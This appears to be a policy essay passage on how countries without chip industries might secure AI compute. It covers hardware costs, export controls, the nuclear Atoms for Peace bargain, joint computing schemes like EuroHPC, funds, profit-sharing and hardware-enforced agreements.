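Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which leaves very little room for users' documents and conversations, so a hospital would want two servers. At the $50,000 per chip assumed above, they would cost $800,000. This is affordable as an emergency reserve, but a whole country's public services would need hundreds or thousands of chips, even with a free model.

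A strict chip cap could rule out even the reserve. MIRI's draft agreement allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and 16 H100s have only 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little to hold the model. Sixteen H200s would count the same under the cap and could hold it.

The supply of new open models also depends on Beijing. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company can later switch off these kinds of access. The controls would not apply to models that are already public.

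According to Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the draft applies to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10²⁶ training operations, or abilities in the world's top ten. A successor to Kimi K3 would probably be covered. Beijing seems willing to allow the release of such models for now, since Stan reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and obtained the right to release theirs openly. A country that builds its services on Chinese models can keep the versions it has but can't count on getting later ones.

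Washington could interfere as well. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that the administration might ban leading Chinese models. A ban in the United States wouldn't stop a Brazilian ministry from running Kimi on its own servers, but if the ministry rented servers from Amazon or Microsoft, its provider might no longer dare to host the model.

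### Importing AI on better terms

Leicht proposes that countries import frontier AI under long-term agreements. A government would negotiate with the major developers for its own use and secure guarantees for contracts between those developers and the country's companies. He distinguishes three risks, because a remedy for a price rise does little against an embargo.

To guard against rising prices, a country needs software that lets it swap one supplier's model for another's. Supply may also be squeezed if a provider gives scarce compute to customers it cares about more. AI services can't be stored like oil, so a shortage hurts at once, and Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and home. In case of a complete cut-off, he would rely on a small, secure data centre for national security and on a company in a friendly country, such as France's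 Mistral, whose models are good enough to fall back on. Gupta would add contract terms that forbid a provider from withdrawing its service during a war and require it to disclose any important change to a model.

A contract with a developer would not have helped in June 2026, because Anthropic had to obey the US government whatever its contracts said. An importing country would also need a commitment from the US government, perhaps a notice period or an exemption for named hospitals and power companies. Such commitments may not be worth much. Leicht thinks the closest thing to what he has in mind is a technology deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled.

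The small secure data centre is easier to arrange and need not be expensive. The country in the earlier example uses an average of 4,000 chips out of 10,000. If 2,000 of them do essential work around the clock, it could own those for about $40 million a year and rent the rest by the hour for $53 million. The $93 million total is less than the $105 million it would pay to rent everything and less than half the cost of owning everything. A small data centre would probably cost more per chip to run, but even at 30 per cent more, the country would pay no more than if it rented everything. Its essential services would also keep running if a foreign provider closed its account.

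## What arrangements for sharing access have been proposed?

A country that buys or rents chips depends on suppliers and governments that can refuse it access. Several proposals would bind those suppliers by agreement to provide other countries with chips, AI services or money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, sorts such schemes by whether they share the resources for developing AI, the use of finished AI systems, or the income. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that each suits a different aim. Chips and training help a country build its own AI but may also spread dangerous abilities. Access to finished systems is probably easier to arrange. Money lets the recipient choose how to spend it but may give it no part in developing the technology.

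### The nuclear bargain

Proposals for sharing access usually take nuclear energy as their model. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let IAEA inspectors check. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* reprints the text.

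Under the bargain, the United States, and later Russia and China, helped build hundreds of research reactors in more than three dozen countries, including Jamaica, Ghana and Vietnam, according to Argonne National Laboratory (2022). Countries also got help using radiation to treat cancer, breed crops and control insects. In 2024 the IAEA's technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed.

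The sums are small, though. The fund behind the programme had a target of €96 million for 2024 and reached 95 per cent of it. Divided equally, that is about €600,000 per country, roughly the price of twenty H100s, although donors also gave additional money. The IAEA's accounts show that 111 of its 177 members paid their share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing.

Recipients of nuclear technology have complained more about control than about money. Each supplier government decides what it will sell and to whom, but since 1974 the main suppliers have coordinated their conditions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They formed it after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that many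 developing countries see the group as a "cartel" that denies them what the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties has warned that limits on Article IV of the treaty widen the gap between rich and poor countries. *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026) repeats the grievance and claims a right to produce nuclear fuel at home.

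Some of the conditions came later. In 1997, after the discovery of secret weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Joining is voluntary, but several suppliers want to make it a condition of new sales. Brazil calls this an unnecessary burden when the nuclear powers are doing too little to disarm. Pakistan complains that the suppliers treat India better.

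The early sharing of nuclear technology also served the donors. According to TIME, Atoms for Peace sponsored Africa's first reactor, which started up in Congo in 1959. In the same decade, the American military got almost two thirds of its uranium from a Congolese mine through a secret deal with Belgium.

Suppliers reply that clear conditions make nuclear trade easier, and the United States has argued that Article IV gives no unconditional right to technology. Maletta and colleagues count 25 US cooperation agreements covering 49 countries. Both sides can find support in the treaty, because "the fullest possible exchange" sets no quantity, price or date. An AI agreement that promised "fair access" would lead to the same dispute. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is even vaguer and would only require members to collaborate in good faith on ways to distribute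 the benefits of safe AI.

### Chips in return for rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most countries that accepted the rules could join. Each recipient could choose among cheaper use of leading AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. The countries that gain most from frontier AI would pay for these benefits.

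In return, members would regulate any frontier AI developer on their territory and help keep chips and dangerous models away from non-members. They would negotiate safety standards together and write them into their own laws, and a central body and the other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and software. Kenya would give up little by agreeing to this, since it has no frontier developer to regulate. The UAE would give up more, because it wants to host some of the world's largest data centres.

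The Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, offers less. Chip-producing countries would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that meet certain standards. A new international AI agency would develop the standards and monitor compliance. A compliant country would have to supervise large training runs and keep track of its chips. It would mainly get permission to buy, and its companies would still have to pay Nvidia. Small purchases would remain unrestricted.

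Belfield proposes starting with a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Audits and security features built into the chips would follow. Exporters would refuse to supply countries outside the arrangement only after those steps.

Belfield's scheme would appeal to a country like Malaysia because the test would be published. Malaysia's own export permits did not keep it off the American list of November 2026, but under the scheme it could at least find out what it had to do. However, the nuclear suppliers kept adding conditions, and chip exporters could do the same. Belfield accepts that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the divide between countries that pass and those that don't, but replies that export controls already exist and the scheme would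 provide a way out of them.

Both schemes are still proposals. The US government has so far kept sole power to set conditions, and its packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers do not guarantee a licence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a harsher variant, in which certified countries would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A poor country might then join mainly to avoid these restrictions.

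### Jointly owned computers

Countries could also own the machines together. The best-known model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its members pay roughly according to national income, and each has one vote on its council. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several plans for an AI laboratory of this kind, including a "Multinational AGI Consortium". *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that such a body could offer safe AI to members that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

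A joint international AI laboratory would need very large sums from governments. It would also have to protect its models from theft, whereas particle physicists can publish what they find. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Bostrom (2025) doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could protect its models or keep up with private companies.

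Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, was more of a business. Members shared the cost of the satellites, earned a return and voted largely in proportion to their investment and use, but each country also had one vote in a separate assembly. The American share began at 61 per cent and fell as others joined. Intelsat gave international telephone and television links to countries that could not launch a satellite. Countries without chip factories now need similar access to technology they cannot make. The Soviet Union set up a rival system. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company, but they kept a small intergovernmental body to ensure that it kept serving poor and remote places.

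Belfield's other proposal, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies, would be much more exclusive. The partners would build giant computing clusters, probably in the United States, and train frontier models on them. Belfield expects the cost to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Members could use the models over a network, or licensed organisations in each country could run copies under supervision. Members would have to accept strict security, and perhaps also join the Secure Chips Agreement. The American government would make the main decisions, and an unhappy ally could complain or leave. The F-35 fighter programme was organised similarly, with partners divided into three tiers by how much they paid, and it became notorious for delays and rising costs.

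This partnership could leave countries outside it worse off. In its later stages, chip makers might sell their best chips preferentially, or exclusively, to the partnership for a time. Kenya and Brazil are not among the likely members Belfield names, so their companies would then be served after the partnership's. The allies could threaten to start a rival project, but Belfield considers that a distant second best, since the East Asian members rely on American military protection.

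### How EuroHPC shares its machines

EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Union and more than thirty countries, already operates a jointly owned system of supercomputers. It has bought them since 2018 and has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–27. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has around 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is substantial for research, but only about 0.16 per cent of the world's compute in January 2026.

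The rule for dividing the time is simple:

share of computing time = share of the machine's total cost

The EU paid half the cost of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with about 11,900 AMD chips, and a group of mostly northern European countries paid the rest. Researchers anywhere in the participating countries can apply for the EU's half of the computing time, and experts judge the applications. The contributing countries divide the other half in proportion to what each paid. A country that paid 5 per cent of the total cost would get the equivalent of about 600 chips running around the clock, without having to build or staff a data centre.

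Start-ups and small companies can also get free computing time. Requests for more than 50,000 chip-hours, or about 70 chips for a month, go through a fuller review. The machines are for civilian work, and researchers who use them for free are generally expected to publish their results. The EU holds half the votes on the governing board, and the participating countries share the other half, partly according to their contributions.

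Chatham House suggests that smaller groups, such as the Gulf states or the Nordic countries, might coordinate more easily than the whole EU. An African group could also copy the rule, but the European version relies on a rich central budget to pay about half the cost. Joint ownership also does not secure the next delivery, because EuroHPC buys its AI chips from American companies.

### Funds and pooled compute

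Poorer countries have mostly asked for a fund. In September 2024 a UN advisory body proposed one to help them get computing power, data and skills, financed by voluntary contributions from governments and companies. It also proposed a network of training centres, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, but neither distributes computing power. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for contributions to the fund, with a target of $3 billion.

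The table converts this and other sums into H100s at the release price of $34,000. It overstates how many chips each sum could buy, since the money would also have to cover costs such as training, data or electricity.

| Scheme | Sum | Stage | H100s it could buy at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI fund (2025) | $60 billion | Proposed | 1.8 million |
| UN fund | $3 billion | Requested | 88,000 |
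| UAE's projects in Africa (2025) | $1 billion | Promised | 29,000 |
| Current AI (2025) | $400 million | Initial commitments | 12,000 |
| American partnership for inclusive AI (2024) | $100 million | Pledged | 2,900 |

Current AI grew out of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A French government commission had earlier called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest, a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries, and a world AI organisation with binding standards. Current AI raised most of the €500 million from governments, foundations and companies. It hopes for $2.5 billion in all, the largest and least certain sum in the table, but it supports open data and software more than data centres. The $100 million in the last row comes from a Biden administration programme that GovAI cites as a sign of growing American interest in sharing.

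The India summit produced a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of successful uses. The large sums came from business. India's technology minister spoke of more than $250 billion in planned infrastructure, and Microsoft said it was on course to spend $50 billion on AI in the Global South by 2030. This is investment rather than sharing, because companies will own what they build and charge for its use.

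China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China has offered developing countries training and the use of open models, but it can hardly offer many chips while its own companies are short of them. The proposal did not specify who would pay or how members would vote. The US government evidently takes the idea seriously, since the State Department's draft letter against rival initiatives was apparently aimed at such a body.

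Pledges to share access to AI chips are much easier to find than chips that are actually shared. India's subsidised pool of processors serves only India. The most concrete plan in Africa is still from Cassava, a telecoms company that has to recover its costs. A fund could pay part of what universities and clinics spend on renting chips, which would be quicker than building new public data centres.

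### Shares in income or ownership

If chips are too scarce or too sensitive to share, countries might share the profits instead. Bostrom suggests doing this through the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. Investors would fund the development, and each company's managers, shareholders and home government would share control. The home government would promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

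A country could own a large stake in a company without having many votes. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and would perhaps allow only citizens of countries that accept common AI rules to hold the two classes with more votes. Suppose a company has 900 shares with one vote, 90 with ten and 10 with a thousand, for a total of 11,800 votes. A country that bought 200 of the one-vote shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but have only 1.7 per cent of the votes. The holders of the ten 1,000-vote shares would have 85 per cent of the votes.

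Share ownership is also very unequal. Bostrom replies that the alternatives may be worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90–0.92. If Americans alone owned AGI, in equal parts, it would be about 0.96, because 96 per cent of the world's people would have nothing. Open investment is therefore slightly more equal by this measure, but someone in Kenya with no savings would get nothing directly from either arrangement. A government, charity or pension fund would have to buy shares on that person's behalf.

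Part of this arrangement already exists, since anyone with money and a brokerage account can buy shares in Nvidia, Google's parent company or Meta. It still lacks the promises to foreign owners and a plan to buy shares for the poor.

Windfall proposals don't require recipients to invest. In the original version, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would sign a contract to give away part of their profits once these passed a threshold such as 1 per cent of world output. That would now be about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. If a company earned that much and gave away a tenth, it would provide about $14 for every person on Earth, or $170 for each of the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

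Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, thinks the clause is too weak, because companies can shift or reinvest profits to stay below a threshold. The essay proposes a global fund that would pay everyone a dividend, starting with the poorest. The fund might hold shares in AI companies, receive taxes on AI profits or charge firms that replace their workers. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money for decades, typically $1,000–$2,000 a year, though the state can cut it when its budget is tight. Yelizarova also cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when many people sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers because they needed cash and didn't know what the vouchers were worth. No one has yet committed to pay into a global fund, and *Plan A* is just as vague about the income it would offer other countries.

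### Why money is not the same as access

Countries could use money from any of these schemes to buy AI only if someone was allowed to sell it to them. Bostrom acknowledges that an AI company's home government could restrict exports of its products, even to countries whose citizens owned much of the company. COVAX also had money, but vaccine manufacturers served other buyers first.

Where sales are allowed, a fixed supply limits what extra money can do. Suppose buyers spend $5 billion on 100,000 chips, or $50,000 each. If a fund gives poorer countries another $1 billion for chips and makers can't produce more, the price rises to

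($5 billion + $1 billion) ÷ 100,000 = $60,000

The poorer countries benefit by getting a sixth of the chips, but the world has no more compute than before and the chip makers collect the extra billion. A reserved share at an agreed price would give these countries more chips for the same money. It would also give them access in a crisis, when other buyers could otherwise outbid them.

But a country with hardly any electricity or trained staff may be better off with cash, which it can spend on power lines now and AI services later.

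### Chips that enforce the terms

Several designs would build an agreement into the hardware, so that countries could rely less on each other's promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with a security processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could report how the chip had been used, or block uses that broke agreed rules. Belfield mentions chips that can't join large clusters. Exporters might sell these to countries they would otherwise refuse. A hospital could run a trained model on a few of them, but nobody could easily train a frontier model on thousands.

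Hardware could also give countries a veto. In Bostrom's version, each of several countries holds a secret digital key and regularly sends a signed message to an AI company's data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. The number of countries that must act together to stop them is

countries needed = keys − messages required + 1

With nine keys and four required messages, it would take six countries to halt the data centres. If the United States seized the company from its foreign owners, six countries could stop them until the US government backed down. This veto would be a strong bargaining tool for countries that have few others, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to provide a service.

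The same technique could work against recipients. If chips in Nairobi needed a regular signal from Washington, Kenya would own hardware that the United States could switch off within hours, and would lose the main advantage of having chips at home. A fair agreement would therefore have to settle who controls the signal before any chips are shipped.

Another obstacle is trust in the design, since the country that makes a security processor could hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs either design the processor together or each supply one, with the chip locking itself if the two processors disagree. This might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent. Third countries could trust such a chip as long as the blocs didn't collude, but they might fear collusion after a deal between the United States and China.

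Inspectors would also take finished chips at random and examine them in detail. If they tested one in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one bad chip would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of tampered chips. It is 63 per cent for a thousand of them but less than 10 per cent for a hundred, so someone targeting one small country would probably escape. Aarne and Petrie would assign chips to customers at random, which would make it hard to send the bad ones to a chosen victim.

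Some commercial chips already have security processors, but the international version does not exist. It would need a common design, supervised factories and a way to deal with the millions of chips already in use.

### Sharing robots

None of the sharing schemes described here covers robots. The closest proposal is *Plan A*'s system of tradable robot permits, which leaves other countries' shares to negotiation.

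Part of the reason may be that robots are harder to share than compute. A researcher in Estonia can use chips in Finland at night and leave them to someone else in the morning, but a robot packing boxes in São Paulo can't also pack them in Nairobi. A fund could lease robots to hospitals or farms, or a robot maker could pay part of its profits into a common pool, but someone would have to work out who repairs the machines and who controls their software. As long as Chinese companies are competing to sell robots abroad at falling prices, loans for buyers would probably help more than a sharing institution.

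### The main objections

Markets may well provide ordinary chatbots to most countries, so one objection to sharing arrangements is that they are unnecessary. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. But markets are less likely to provide scarce chips to a university that can't pay, or to keep a service running when a government orders a company to stop.

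The spread of dangerous abilities is a more serious worry, and India's 1974 nuclear test shows that it can happen. Many of the research reactors that suppliers provided also ran on highly enriched uranium, which makes it easier to build a bomb. Governments later spent decades removing this uranium, and by April 2020 they had cleared it from 33 countries and Taiwan, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). O'Keefe warns that a country could similarly take shared chips or models and then leave the agreement.

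A donor can reduce this risk by letting others use a model without giving them the model itself, or by starting with AI for cyber defence and for spotting epidemics. The United States already shares data with China to prevent satellite collisions, because a collision would hurt both countries. But the safest forms of sharing are also the easiest to withdraw, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

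This raises the objection that donors would gain too much control. GovAI points out that a country could end up worse off than before if it planned around promised benefits and the donor then broke the promise. Conditions can also hold a country back, for instance if it must use the donor's cloud or may not develop competing models. Some governments would count such dependence as a success. Possible remedies include handing over chips in advance, fixing quantities and dates, and giving recipients a vote on any change of terms. O'Keefe would let recipients take the lead in saying what benefits they want. These measures would make a broken promise visible and give a superpower more to lose by it, though they could not force it to keep its word.

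Sharing might also intensify competition. In some models of an AI race, a lagging country joins only once shared technology has brought it close enough to win. This concern hardly applies to Kenya, but it is a reason for the United States to hesitate before sharing with China, and perhaps with a rich ally that wants to develop frontier AI itself.

Voluntary funds tend to stay small, as the IAEA's shows, and the UN's $3 billion would be modest even if it arrived in full. An automatic charge would be more dependable. The five largest American technology companies expected to spend over $700 billion in 2026, and 1 per cent of that would be $7 billion a year, more than twice the UN's target. The French commission's "1% AI" idea is similar. But the American government would have to collect the charge or let others do so, and in 2025 it broke off trade talks with Canada over a much smaller tax.
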